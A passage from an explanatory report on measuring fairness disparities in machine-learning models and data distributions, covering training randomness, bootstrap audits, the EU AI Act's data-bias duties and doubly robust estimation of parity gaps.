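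The 40% fall was measured, though all 50 trials drew on the same 32,561 people and so share whatever is unusual about them. The limits of 0.04 and 0.08 are extrapolations and deserve less confidence. In Chen and colleagues' own simulation, δ was hard to recover from samples of practical size. They also fitted learning curves to a model that predicts star ratings from the text of book reviews. Its squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women, but the fitted limits were 0.0011 and 0.0013. Those limits imply that a model trained on enough reviews could predict readers' ratings almost perfectly, which is hard to believe.

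A direct experiment on the same reviews is more convincing. Only 18% of them were of books by women. When Chen and colleagues added reviews of women's books and held the number of reviews of men's books fixed, the error for women fell far below the error for men, as it should if the gap came from a difference in variance. But collecting more data doesn't always help. When a model predicted deaths from intensive care notes, its error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the learning curves suggested that more notes would not reduce them. Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and fuller patient histories instead.

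### The order of the training data

A method can score well on the expected discrimination level even when single runs vary widely, because opposite gaps cancel. For *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict income from US census data. They trained it 50 times in each of three conditions, changing both the initial weights and the order of the data, only the weights, or only the order. They measured fairness by average odds, the mean of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates.

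Changing the data order alone produced about as much variation in fairness as changing both the order and the initial weights, while changing the weights alone produced far less. Fairness also varied within each run from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next. These changes had an average correlation of 0.94 between runs with the same data order but different initial weights. For runs with the same weights but different orders, the correlation was 0.04. The contrast was similar in two other prediction tasks.

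The most recent updates seem to have most of the effect on fairness scores. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved models with different training histories and trained them further on one common sequence of records. Their fairness scores converged within about an epoch. A developer can exploit this by choosing the order of the records. The researchers reduced the gap about as much as some established bias-mitigation methods do by making high- and low-earning women equally common towards the end of one last epoch. Another order enlarged the gap with little loss of overall accuracy. A model could therefore pass an audit because of a data order that the next retraining will not repeat.

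The same finding suggests that measuring fairness across the epochs of a single run can substitute for retraining. The fairness scores from 200 epochs of one run had nearly the same distribution as the final scores from 200 separate runs. Training one model for 50 epochs and measuring each takes about a fiftieth of the compute needed to train 50 models. But the researchers kept the same division into training and test records throughout, so the substitute measures the effect of randomness in training but not the effect of a different training sample. They also tested it mainly on a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons.

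Ordinary accuracy checks may not reveal this kind of variation. Across the six runs of Ginjala and colleagues' speech model, the error rate varied by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings similar to the training data, but by 8.57 points on a more diverse collection of speech. The run with the lowest error rate on the held-out recordings had the highest on the diverse collection.

### Refitting and re-evaluating

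An auditor can find out how much the training sample matters by comparing refitting a model with re-evaluating it. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, made this comparison on eight datasets. In one experiment, they drew 1,000 records, trained a classifier on them, measured its fairness and repeated this 10,000 times. In the other, they trained one classifier and measured its fairness on 10,000 subsamples of 1,000 records. Fairness varied considerably, most visibly in a dataset of home-equity credit applications.

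Re-evaluating one model shows only the variation due to the evaluation sample, while refitting it each time adds the variation due to training. For the four kinds of borrower, with 100 past borrowers of each kind and 1,000 test applicants, repeated evaluation of one model gives parity gaps with a standard deviation of about 0.015. Refitting before each evaluation raises the standard deviation to about 0.030. Both figures apply only to these sample sizes. Likewise, the variation among models trained on 1,000 records is what a lender with 1,000 records should expect, and a lender with 30,000 should expect less.

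Ehyaei and colleagues calculate the largest gap that a given classifier could have in any population within a set distance of the sample, rather than averaging over the refitted models. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people's features would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They tested this on 10,000 classifiers, each trained on 1,000 credit records, and the worst-case gap usually exceeded the classifier's gap in the full dataset. The worst-case gap allows for a change in the applicants, but it still describes one classifier.

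Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, do assess the procedure. They study models trained under a constraint that caps unfairness at a chosen level. In linear regression, the cap applies to the share of the model's explained variation that comes from attributes such as race, sex and age. To find out how often the resulting models exceed the cap, they propose a nested bootstrap:

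1. Draw a sample of records, with replacement, from the whole dataset.
2. Split this sample into a training part and a validation part.
3. Draw a second sample, with replacement, from the training part, and fit a model to it under the constraint.
4. Measure the model's unfairness and accuracy on the validation part.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times, then go back to step 1 and repeat the whole process many times.

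The outer loop simulates collecting a new dataset, and the inner loop simulates the uncertainty in fitting a model to it. The auditor gets a distribution of unfairness and accuracy over all the fitted models, and can calculate the share that break a legal limit.

Resampling the records before splitting them is a weakness. Drawing with replacement creates duplicates, and the split can put copies of the same record in both the training and validation sets. If 80% of the records go to training, about 40% of the validation records will also have a copy in the training set. This hardly matters for regressions with a dozen coefficients, but a flexible model that memorises its training data would look better than it is. Splitting the records before resampling them avoids the problem.

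Panero and colleagues applied their methods to the grades of 20,800 law students and the reoffending records of 5,855 COMPAS defendants. On both datasets, the unfairness of the fitted models clustered around the cap, with some models exceeding it, and the spread was wider for COMPAS. A developer who must stay under a legal limit should therefore set the cap below that limit, by a margin that depends on the data.

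They distinguish a regulator, who asks whether a procedure usually produces compliant models, from an analyst, who asks whether one particular model complies. For the analyst they recommend a Bayesian calculation, which gives a range of plausible coefficients given the data. The ordinary model-level interval answers the analyst's question better, because a deployed model's coefficients are already known.

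### Audits after an update

An organisation that has already retrained several times may want to know whether the updates made its disparities better or worse. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, compare each updated model with the original one, which they call frozen. In every reporting period, both models score the same newly labelled people. The quantity of interest is

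change = average over periods of ( |gap of updated model| − |gap of frozen model| )

where the gap is in true positive or false positive rates. A negative change means that updating reduced the disparity.

Using absolute values can bias the estimated change. Suppose the frozen model has a true positive rate of 50% in both groups, while the updated model has 50% in one and 55% in the other, so the true change is +5 percentage points. Chance differences inflate the frozen model's estimated gap, as they inflated the summaries that Lum and colleagues corrected, so the auditor subtracts too much. With 500 relevant people in one group and 2,000 in the other, the estimates average +3.05 percentage points. Adding more periods of the same size reduces the scatter but not the bias. Over ten periods, the usual 95% bootstrap interval contained the true change in only 12% of simulated audits.

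The way an auditor constructs the interval also affects the verdict. The percentile bootstrap takes its limits, L and U, directly from the resampled estimates. The "basic" bootstrap reflects them around the original estimate, giving limits of 2 × estimate − U and 2 × estimate − L. Ceross and Zhu compared the two on 2,000 audits of twenty simulated updating histories, with 1,250 people in each period. They counted an audit as conclusive if its interval lay entirely inside or entirely outside a margin of half a percentage point either way.

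| | Percentile | Basic |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the 95% interval | 92.20% | 84.55% |
| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Incorrect conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive | 1,919 | 1,581 |
| Errors among conclusive audits | 3.7% | 10.3% |

The two intervals use the same records and have the same width. The basic interval gives more firm answers, which an organisation probably wants, but 13 of its 43 errors were false findings that updating had reduced the disparity. Neither interval is better in every case. In the example with a true change of +5 points, the basic interval had 69% coverage, compared with 12% for the percentile interval.

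All of this concerns updates that have already happened. Ceross and Zhu hold the completed series of models fixed and state that an updating policy's expected future performance needs a separate evaluation. Their method is therefore model-level inference applied to a series of models.

Ajarra and Basu try to control future updates instead. The owner tells the auditor which class of models it may switch to, and the auditor looks for models in that class with the same parity gap as the current one. The owner could then adopt one of them without changing the audited result. An earlier proposal required the new model to give the same answers on a set of test cases, which in practice left almost no room to change the model. Ajarra and Basu's approach works for any finite class of models but not for every infinite one. It also measures the gap on the population that supplied the audit sample, so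 it offers no protection if the applicant population changes, which is one reason to update a model.

### Cost and dependence on the method

Refitting is expensive. In their simulations of linear regression, Panero and colleagues used 100 outer and 20 inner samples, or 2,000 inner fits for each dataset, which is practical for a small regression. But Ganesh and colleagues cite a cost of about $450,000 for one training run of a model similar to GPT-3, so 50 runs would cost over $20 million. Ginjala and colleagues calculated how many runs per system a developer would need to detect a difference of 0.5 between two systems in the ratio of worst to best group error rates. They found that it would take five runs for ethnic groups and 94 for accents, and they interpret 94 as more than anyone will train. These numbers are based on only six runs and changed substantially when the training data grew,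 so a developer can't assume they apply to another system.

A second objection is that the expected disparity may not match that of any model in use. The bank with 25 past borrowers of each kind has an expected thresholded gap of 0.09, but every model it is likely to train has a gap of 0, 0.3 or 0.6. If the deployed model has no gap, the average wrongly suggests that it does. Reporting the whole distribution, as Panero and colleagues do, is more informative, but it still does not show which of these models the bank is using.

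The expected disparity does not describe the borrowers either. It changes with the size of the training sample, from 0.09 to 0.01 in this example, although the population stays the same. It also changes with the algorithm, and is zero for a method that always drops U. This dependence is useful to a developer who is choosing between algorithms or deciding how many records to collect. Someone who wants to know about the borrowers needs a quantity that is defined without reference to a training method, such as the parity gap in D.

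## The case for measuring disparities in the data distribution

When an audit finds a disparity in a model, the developer has to decide whether retraining would help. If the population has no disparity, the model's disparity came from an unrepresentative training sample, and a larger sample should reduce it. If the population has one, a model trained on more records will only learn it more accurately. To help institutions tell a bad sample from a bad data process, Rudoler and colleagues use criteria that depend only on the data distribution, so an auditor can state and estimate them without referring to any fitted model.

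A model can have a parity gap even when the data distribution has none. Suppose, in the example with four kinds of borrower, that U has no effect on repayment, so the chance of repaying is the logistic function of V alone. The groups still differ in how often U is +1, but D no longer depends on U, so the data-level parity gap is zero. Suppose also that the bank scores each applicant by the repayment rate among 100 past borrowers with the same U and V. By chance, those with U = +1 will have repaid slightly more or less often than those with U = −1, which gives the model a parity gap. Over repeated training samples, the gaps average zero with a standard deviation of about 0.027, and about 6% of the models have a gap of at least 0.05 in either direction. Even a precise measurement of one model's gap would not show an auditor that chance had produced it.

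With 10,000 past borrowers of each kind, the standard deviation falls to about 0.003. In the original population, where U does affect repayment, the gaps average 0.140 no matter how many records the bank collects.

Rudoler and colleagues say that nobody should deploy the unlucky model, and that the data-level result helps to show whether a better sample would fix it. Their discussion is not quite consistent about how the two kinds of audit relate. They first urge readers to think of fairness as a property of the data-generating process "rather than" of a particular model, then call data fairness a complement to model fairness and not necessarily a replacement for it. The second position is easier to defend, since a gap of zero in D does not help applicants whom a badly trained model has refused.

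The retraining argument is also stronger for small samples than for unrepresentative ones, although Rudoler and colleagues mention both. Their method assumes that the records are independent draws from the population of interest. If a bank has repayment records only for people whom earlier loan officers approved, D is the chance of repayment among approved borrowers. Adding more records of the same kind will only make the estimate of that chance more precise. To find out whether the sample is unrepresentative, the bank needs information from outside it.

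### Admissions without an algorithm

Data-level inference can also apply where there is no model to audit. Asemota and Hooker considered two simpler ways for a university to check its admissions. It could compare the groups' admission rates, but that would ignore everything in the applications. It could also train a model to predict the decisions and audit that model, but the usual margin of error would then describe one approximation to the admissions process and leave out the error made in fitting it.

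The two versions of the paper define Y differently in this example, which changes what a gap in D means. In the 2025 version, Y is the admissions decision. D(x) is then the share of applicants with features x whom the university admits, so a gap in D describes what the admissions officers did. In the revision, the university uses applications to predict an outcome Y, such as graduation. D(x) would then be the chance of graduating, and a gap in D would describe what would happen if the university ranked applicants by perfectly accurate predictions. That gap doesn't depend on the officers' actual decisions, so a university that suspects its officers of bias needs the 2025 definition.

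Some systems combine a model with human judgement, as when a model recommends a decision and a person makes it. Asemota and Hooker think both data-level and model-level inference are arguably relevant here, and that the choice depends on the context and the level at which the institution wants to intervene. If it can change only the model, it should audit the model. If it could also change which facts staff see or how they use them, data on final decisions are relevant too.

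### The data-level gaps

The data-level parity and equal opportunity gaps use D(x) where a model audit uses the model's score. The equal opportunity gap suits the admissions example better under the revision's reading, in which Y is graduation. The gap then compares people who would graduate, and shows whether accurate predictions would rate them equally highly in both groups. If Y is instead the admissions decision, the gap covers only people the university admitted and provides little information about those it turned away.

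An exact formula connects the parity gap in D with the raw gap, the difference between the groups' actual rates of Y = 1:

raw gap = parity gap in D + (average of Y − D(X) in group 1) − (average of Y − D(X) in group 0)

The last two terms measure how far each group's outcomes differ from what the features predict. Coots and colleagues found such differences at the online lender. Both terms are zero for the four kinds of borrower.

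The parity gap also differs from an average treatment effect, the quantity that targeted learning most often estimates. A treatment effect of group on outcome would be

E[ E[Y | G = 1, X] ] − E[ E[Y | G = 0, X] ]

The treatment-effect formula compares members of the two groups who have the same features, then averages the differences over everyone's features. The result has a causal meaning only if no unrecorded factor affects both group and outcome, and if each combination of features occurs in both groups. The parity gap instead applies one rule, D, to both groups and averages the results over each group's own features. For the four kinds of borrower, the treatment-effect formula gives zero because borrowers with the same U and V repay equally often whatever their group.

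Rudoler and colleagues prefer the parity gap partly because group membership is usually immutable, which makes it unclear what a person's outcome in the other group would mean. This is a reason not to interpret the treatment-effect formula causally. But an auditor can still use the formula to describe how differently similar people fare, which the parity gap can miss completely.

### Unequal treatment with a parity gap of zero

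Suppose a university has the same number of applicants from two groups and admits 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0. Its records contain only the month in which each application arrived, which is unrelated to group or to the decision Y. Among applicants from any given month, half belong to each group and half get in, so D(x) is 0.5 for everyone. The parity gap, the equal opportunity gap and both thresholded gaps are therefore zero, while the raw gap and the treatment-effect formula are both 0.4.

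This happens because D(x) averages over the groups before the comparison. If officers favour one group directly and the recorded features do not reveal who belongs to it, the parity gap does not reflect that favouritism, which is a serious weakness in a measure meant for admissions.

Rudoler and colleagues therefore add a second measure, conditional mutual information:

I(Y; G | X) = E[ log( p(G, Y | X) / ( p(G | X) p(Y | X) ) ) ]

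Among people with the same features, the measure divides how often a combination of group and outcome occurs by how often it would occur if group and outcome were unrelated. It then averages the logarithm of this ratio over the population. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats, and its maximum for two groups and two outcomes is about 0.693.

At the university, admitted members of group 1 make up 35% of applicants. They would make up 25% if decisions were unrelated to group, so the ratio is 1.4. The same is true of rejected members of group 0. The other two combinations of group and decision each make up 15% of applicants, a ratio of 0.6. The conditional mutual information is 0.7 × log 1.4 + 0.3 × log 0.6, or about 0.082 nats.

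The measure is never negative, and it is zero only if group and outcome are independent among people with the same features. It also detects differences that cancel out. Suppose a university has two equally large departments, each with equal numbers of applicants from both groups. The first admits 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0, and the second does the opposite. If the records include the department, the raw gap, the parity gap and the treatment-effect formula all give zero, but the conditional mutual information is again 0.082. However, because the measure has no sign, a value of 0.082 does not show which group fares worse, or in which department.

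The example with four kinds of borrower is the converse case. Once U and V are known, group doesn't help predict repayment, so the conditional mutual information is zero, yet the parity gap is 0.140. Rudoler and colleagues point out more generally that conditional independence doesn't restrict how the features differ between groups, so a large parity gap can remain.

Zero conditional mutual information doesn't prove that a process ignores group, either. Suppose the university's records also show whether applicants belonged to a certain club. Membership has no effect on admissions, and the university still admits 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0. The correlation between membership and group varies from row to row.

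| Club members in group 1 and group 0 | D for members and non-members | Parity gap | Conditional mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.082 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.62 and 0.38 | 0.144 | 0.053 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.4 | 0 |

The officers behave identically in all three rows. As membership becomes a better guide to group, the conditional mutual information falls and the parity gap rises. When membership identifies the group perfectly, knowing the group adds no information, so the conditional mutual information is zero even though the university discriminates as much as before.

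Conditional mutual information and the parity gap are more useful together than alone, because any raw gap must appear in at least one of them. If conditional mutual information is zero, the raw gap equals the parity gap. A university that reports only the measure that is zero could be hiding a large disparity.

Real data can resemble the last row. Rudoler and colleagues used US census records to compare men and women on whether they earned more than $50,000. They estimated a parity gap of 0.180, with a 95% interval from 0.170 to 0.191, and conditional mutual information of only 0.0008 nats. When they compared white law students with others on passing the bar exam, the parity gap was 0.192 and the conditional mutual information was 0.0001 nats, with an interval that included zero. On these estimates, the recorded features account for nearly all of the association between group and outcome.

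As Asemota and Hooker noted in 2025, relationship status in these census records includes values such as "husband", which settle a person's sex. Among people recorded as husbands, sex does not vary, so it cannot be associated with income. Features like this push the conditional mutual information between sex and income towards zero regardless of how employers treat men and women. A low value therefore does not show that the features innocently explain men's higher earnings.

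### Choosing features

An institution that finds a gap in D can examine which features the gap depends on, then add or remove features to change what even an ideal model would learn. Rudoler and colleagues propose this as a second practical use, alongside decisions about retraining. For the four kinds of borrower, the measures depend on the features as follows.

| Recorded features | Parity gap in D | Conditional mutual information |
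|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.010 |
| V only | 0 | 0.012 |
| U only | 0.140 | 0 |
| U and V | 0.140 | 0 |

The groups repay at rates of 57% and 43% in every row. V predicts repayment better than U, but recording V explains none of the link between group and repayment, and the link is even slightly stronger among people with the same features. Recording U explains the link entirely. Rudoler and colleagues showed the same in a larger simulation, where some features influenced both group and outcome, some influenced only the outcome, and the rest were noise. The true conditional mutual information was zero once the analyst included all the features that influenced both, and the strong predictors of the outcome were no substitute for them.

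In the table, dropping U removes the parity gap, but both groups then get an average score of 50%, although 57% of group 1 and 43% of group 0 repay. Keeping U makes the scores accurate for both groups and gives group 1 higher scores on average. A bank will drop U if it cares most about equal average scores, and will want to keep it if it cares most about treating equally reliable borrowers alike. Data-level inference can measure both consequences, but the bank has to choose between them on other grounds.

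With many features, an analyst needs a way to divide the gap among them. In the 2025 version, Asemota and Hooker added features one at a time in random order, recorded how much each changed the gap, and averaged the changes over many orders. In the census data, marital and relationship status contributed most to the parity gap. Hours worked widened the equal opportunity gap, while education and capital gains narrowed it. For the law students, the law school admission test score mattered most. Asemota and Hooker warned that the method splits the contribution of strongly related features, such as first-year and cumulative grades, between them, so each may look less important than it is.

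These contributions are a starting point for questions about a feature, such as whether the admission test predicts bar passage well enough to justify its effect. They do not measure what would happen if the feature were removed, because related features would take over part of its role. Asemota and Hooker gave no guidance on how to correct an unfair process, and described meeting a mathematical definition of fairness as a small success within the larger setting of human decision-making.

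### Data sets under the EU AI Act

European law will soon require some developers to look for bias in data as well as in models. Article 10 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers the data sets that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording. Developers must examine the data for possible biases that are likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The Act emphasizes cases in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a lender that refuses an applicant never observes whether that person would have repaid the loan.

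These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which according to the National Law Review include education and credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

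Article 10 does not name a measure of bias or require a margin of error. It refers to data sets, which are the actual records, whereas data-level inference concerns the population behind them. The Act partly addresses this difference by requiring the records to be sufficiently representative and to have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. A developer could meet the duty to examine the data in many ways, which can lead to different conclusions. For example, a developer who checked the 70/30 university's records for a parity gap in D would report no bias, but comparing admission rates would show a gap of 40 percentage points.

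All of these measures require the developer to know who belongs to which group, which may mean handling protected information such as ethnic origin. The 2026 regulation moved the rules on handling this information from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and widened them. Developers of high-risk systems may process it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Article 4a gives a similar permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems, without obliging them to look for bias. Article 4a already applies, so that developers can prepare for Article 10.

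The developer must delete the protected data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A lender that wants to track whether the disparity among its borrowers is growing may therefore have to collect that data again every year.

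## How a disparity in the data distribution is estimated

To estimate the parity gap in D, an auditor has to start with a fitted model. Training an accurate model, averaging its scores within each group and taking the difference gives a plug-in estimate. Kennedy (2022), in *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning*, explains why such estimates often fail. The averages inherit the model's bias, which for a flexible model usually shrinks more slowly than the sampling error, so the confidence interval narrows around a wrong value as records accumulate.

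In *Demystifying statistical learning based on efficient influence functions*, Hines, Dukes and colleagues (2021) trace the problem to analysts tuning learning algorithms for accurate predictions about individuals rather than for an accurate average. For example, a tree ensemble that stops training early may understate the effect of a feature such as U, which barely reduces its accuracy but shrinks the estimated gap between the groups.

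Targeted learning adds a correction for this bias. For the parity gap, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Split the records at random into a training half and an evaluation half.
2. On the training half, fit two models. One, D̂(x), estimates the outcome probability. The other, π̂(x), estimates π(x), the chance that someone with features x belongs to group 1.
3. On the evaluation half, average D̂(x) within each group.
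4. Correct each average using the residuals, y − D̂(x), which are the differences between the actual outcomes and the scores.
5. Compute the margin of error from the influence function.

D and π are nuisance functions, which the auditor estimates only to calculate the gap. Without the split, a flexible model's residuals would be too small to show its errors, but splitting leaves only half the records for the final estimate. Kennedy describes a standard way to use the rest, called cross-fitting, in which the auditor swaps the two halves, repeats the calculation and averages the results. Rudoler and colleagues split their real datasets only once, using 60% of the records for training.

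### How one record shifts the gap

An influence function measures how much a single observation moves an estimand. To derive one, Hines and colleagues recommend imagining that a tiny share of the population consists of copies of one record, and working out how fast the estimand changes as that share grows from zero. For the average of Y, that rate is the record's value, y, minus the average, so a record's influence is proportional to its distance from the average.

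Write Ψ₁ for the average of D(x) in group 1. Rudoler and colleagues derive its influence function:

φ₁(x, g, y) = [ π(x)(y − D(x)) + 1{g = 1}(D(x) − Ψ₁) ] / P(G = 1)

where 1{g = 1} is 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for everyone else. The second term works as it does for a plain average: another member of group 1 with a high D(x) raises the group's average. The first term is there because a new record also changes D. Another repaid loan among people with features x raises the repayment rate for everyone with those features, and a share π(x) of those people belong to group 1.

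A member of group 0 can therefore change the average for group 1. For example, suppose a group 0 borrower with U = +1 and V = +1 defaults. People with these features repay 83.2% of the time, and 80% of them belong to group 1, so the record's influence on group 1's average, φ₁, is 0.8 × (0 − 0.832) / 0.5, or −1.33. Its influence on group 0's average is +0.47. Its influence on the gap is therefore −1.33 − 0.47, or −1.80, so adding the record to a sample of 2,000 would lower the estimated gap by about 0.0009.

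The auditor gets the estimator by setting the average of the estimated influence function to zero and solving for Ψ₁:

estimate of Ψ₁ = sum of [ π̂(x)(y − D̂(x)) + 1{g = 1}D̂(x) ] / number of people in group 1

The sum runs over the whole evaluation sample, including group 0. For group 0's average, 1 − π̂(x) replaces π̂(x) and 1{g = 0} replaces 1{g = 1}. The standard error of the gap is the standard deviation of φ₁ − φ₀ across the evaluation records, divided by √n. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated gap.

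If the auditor treats a model f as fixed, the residual term disappears, because adding a record to the population changes D but not the scores of an already trained model. Only the second term remains, with f in place of D, which gives the difference in means and the standard error of an ordinary model audit. A data-level audit also needs π̂ and the outcomes of the people in the evaluation sample, which may take years to observe for loans.

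The residual term also widens the interval. If a bank's model equaled D exactly for the four kinds of borrower, the margin with 2,000 evaluation records would be about 0.021 for the model's gap and about 0.031 for the data-level gap. The extra width comes from the randomness of the evaluation outcomes. The formula has no term for chance variation in the training sample, because the correction removes most of that variation's effect. With 100 past borrowers of each kind, the variation gave the uncorrected gaps a standard deviation of 0.026. After the correction, with the group probabilities estimated from the same borrowers, it contributes only about 0.0035.

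The parity gap is in one respect easier to estimate than a treatment effect. The usual treatment-effect estimator divides each residual by an estimated group probability, so a few people who were very unlikely to be in their group can dominate the result. The parity-gap estimator multiplies by that probability instead. Rudoler and colleagues formally assume that π(x) is never exactly 0 or 1. The value "husband" in the census records appears to violate this assumption, but that should do little harm when estimating the parity gap.

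### Correcting the model that ignores U

The bank's model that uses only V has a parity gap of zero, although the gap in D is 0.140. Suppose an auditor takes this model as D̂ and knows the true group probabilities.

| U | V | D(x) | Score from V alone | Average residual | π(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.832 | 0.715 | +0.117 | 0.8 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.599 | 0.715 | −0.117 | 0.2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.401 | 0.285 | +0.117 | 0.8 |
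| −1 | −1 | 0.168 | 0.285 | −0.117 | 0.2 |

Before the correction, both groups have an average score of 0.5. For group 1, the auditor multiplies each residual by π(x), averages over the four equally common kinds of borrower to get 0.035, and divides by the group's share of the population, 0.5. This adds 0.070 to the group's average. For group 0, the weights 0.2 and 0.8 are swapped, so the correction subtracts 0.070. The corrected averages are 0.570 for group 1 and 0.430 for group 0, so the estimated gap is 0.140.

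With 2,000 evaluation records, the interval is about 0.140 ± 0.030, compared with 0 ± 0.019 in the audit of the model. The correction does not change the bank's model, which still scores the groups equally.

For the equal opportunity gap, Rudoler and colleagues replace π(x) with the chance that someone with features x both belongs to the group and has a positive outcome, and average the scores only over people with positive outcomes. In the example, the correction adds 0.085 to group 1's average and subtracts 0.050 from group 0's, so a gap of −0.026 in the model becomes 0.109, the true gap in D. The correction was smaller in the US census data, where it moved the parity gap between men and women from 0.178 to 0.180 and the equal opportunity gap from 0.101 to 0.072.

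### When one of the two models is wrong

In the example the outcome model was badly wrong and the estimate was still right, because the group probabilities were exact. The reason is a short piece of algebra. Averaged over new records, the numerator of the estimate for group 1 is

E[π̂(D − D̂)] + E[πD̂]

It should be E[πD]. Subtracting that and dividing by the group's share of the population gives the bias:

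bias = −E[ (π̂(X) − π(X)) (D̂(X) − D(X)) ] / P(G = 1)

The bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it is zero if either model is exactly right. Statisticians call this double robustness. The next table gives the estimated gap for the four kinds of borrower.

| Outcome model | Group model: 0.8 and 0.2 (true) | Group model: 0.7 and 0.3 | Group model: 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
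| True D | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Half the effect of U | 0.140 | 0.117 | 0.070 |
| No effect of U | 0.140 | 0.093 | 0 |

In the middle cell, the outcome model has half the error of the V-only model, and the group model has a third of the error of a group model that ignores U, so the estimate is off by a sixth of the gap.

Since the formula averages the product across people, unrelated errors also do no harm. If the outcome model were wrong only about U and the group model only about V, the products would cancel. The danger is that both models are wrong about the same feature, which is quite likely in practice because an analyst who records income crudely, or omits an interaction between age and occupation, will probably do so in both.

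Asemota and Hooker noted in 2025 that a model-level audit has no equivalent property. It doesn't need one, because a fixed model's scores are known and there is no nuisance function to estimate.

### Why a good estimate can have a bad interval

For the interval to be valid, the bias must become negligible compared with the sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√n. The product of the two models' errors must therefore shrink faster than 1/√n, which happens if each model's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). For example, if the auditor collects sixteen times as many records, the sampling error falls to a quarter, so it is enough for each model's error to fall to less than half.

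This requirement is much weaker than the one for a plug-in estimate, but it can still be impossible to meet. Kennedy gives the example of a function of 50 features with about five derivatives. At best, the error in learning it shrinks at the rate n^(−1/12), so halving the error takes 4,096 times as many records. *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation* (2023) notes that more elaborate corrections do better when the analyst can assume a certain smoothness, but they restrict the choice of learning algorithm. To improve their chances of reaching the required rate, Rudoler and colleagues combined six types of learner, including a random forest and a neural network, in both the outcome and the group models. They acknowledge that reaching it still depends on the learners and the population.

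When only one model is right, the estimate converges on the true gap, but the interval can be too narrow. Suppose the auditor keeps the outcome model that ignores U and estimates the group probabilities from 100 past borrowers of each kind. Each estimated probability has a standard error of 0.04. Because the outcome model is wrong by 0.117 everywhere, these errors contribute variation to the estimated gap with a standard deviation of about 0.009. The interval's standard error of 0.015 accounts only for variation in the evaluation sample, while the estimate's actual standard deviation is about 0.018. A nominal 95% interval would therefore contain the true gap about 90% of the time. If the outcome model used both features, coverage would be about 94%.

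Rudoler and colleagues tested this in a simulation with five continuous features. One influenced both group and outcome, one influenced only the outcome, and three were irrelevant. The true relations included squared terms. The correctly specified models were logistic regressions that included these terms, and the misspecified models omitted them. For comparison, they also supplied the true probabilities. Each figure comes from 1,000 repetitions with 2,000 evaluation records.

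| Outcome model | Group model | Coverage, 500 training records | Coverage, 10,000 training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | Misspecified | 0.949 | 0.951 |
| Misspecified | True probabilities | 0.953 | 0.955 |
| Correctly specified | Correctly specified | 0.917 | 0.950 |
| Correctly specified | Misspecified | 0.903 | 0.950 |
| Misspecified | Correctly specified | 0.873 | 0.947 |
| Misspecified | Misspecified | 0.679 | 0.720 |

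With one model misspecified, the average estimate was within 0.05 percentage points of the true gap in every case, even where coverage was only 0.873. With both misspecified, the estimates were on average 1.58 points too low with 500 training records and 1.56 points too low with 10,000. The additional data barely reduced the error because the misspecified models could not include squared terms.

The coverage of 0.720 would also fall in a larger audit. It implies a standard error of roughly 1.1 points, which would drop below 0.4 with 20,000 evaluation records. If the bias stayed the same, only about 1% of the intervals would then contain the true gap.

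Coverage recovered from 0.873 to 0.947 as the training sample grew twentyfold and the evaluation sample stayed at 2,000, which made errors in the group model small relative to the sampling error. If both samples grew in proportion, coverage in the example with four kinds of borrower would stay near 90%, because the two sources of error would shrink together. Coverage could fall with a flexible group model that learns more slowly. In Asemota and Hooker's 2025 simulations, coverage was good when either model was misspecified. The revised results limit that finding. Double robustness protects the estimate, but the interval is reliable only when both models are good.

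*Doubly robust inference via calibration* (van der Laan, Luedtke and Carone, 2024) describes a possible fix, which adds one step after the two models are fitted. Each model is recalibrated by fitting a rising step function from its predictions to the actual values, so that, for example, 70% of people with a prediction of 0.7 have a positive outcome. Under some further conditions, the interval is then valid if just one of the models converges to the truth fast enough, even if the other never does. The theory covers averages that depend linearly on the outcome model. The average of D within a group does, so the method looks suitable for the parity gap, although Rudoler and colleagues do not use it.

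Calibration cannot correct the estimated gap when both models leave out the same feature. The scores based on V alone are already perfectly calibrated, and so is a group probability of 0.5 for everyone, but together they give an estimated gap of zero.

### Gaps in yes-or-no decisions

Thresholded gaps are harder to estimate because the decision jumps at the cut-off. A small error in D̂(x) usually changes no decision, but near the cut-off it can turn a refusal into an approval. The influence function describes smooth changes, so it gives no correction for a jump.

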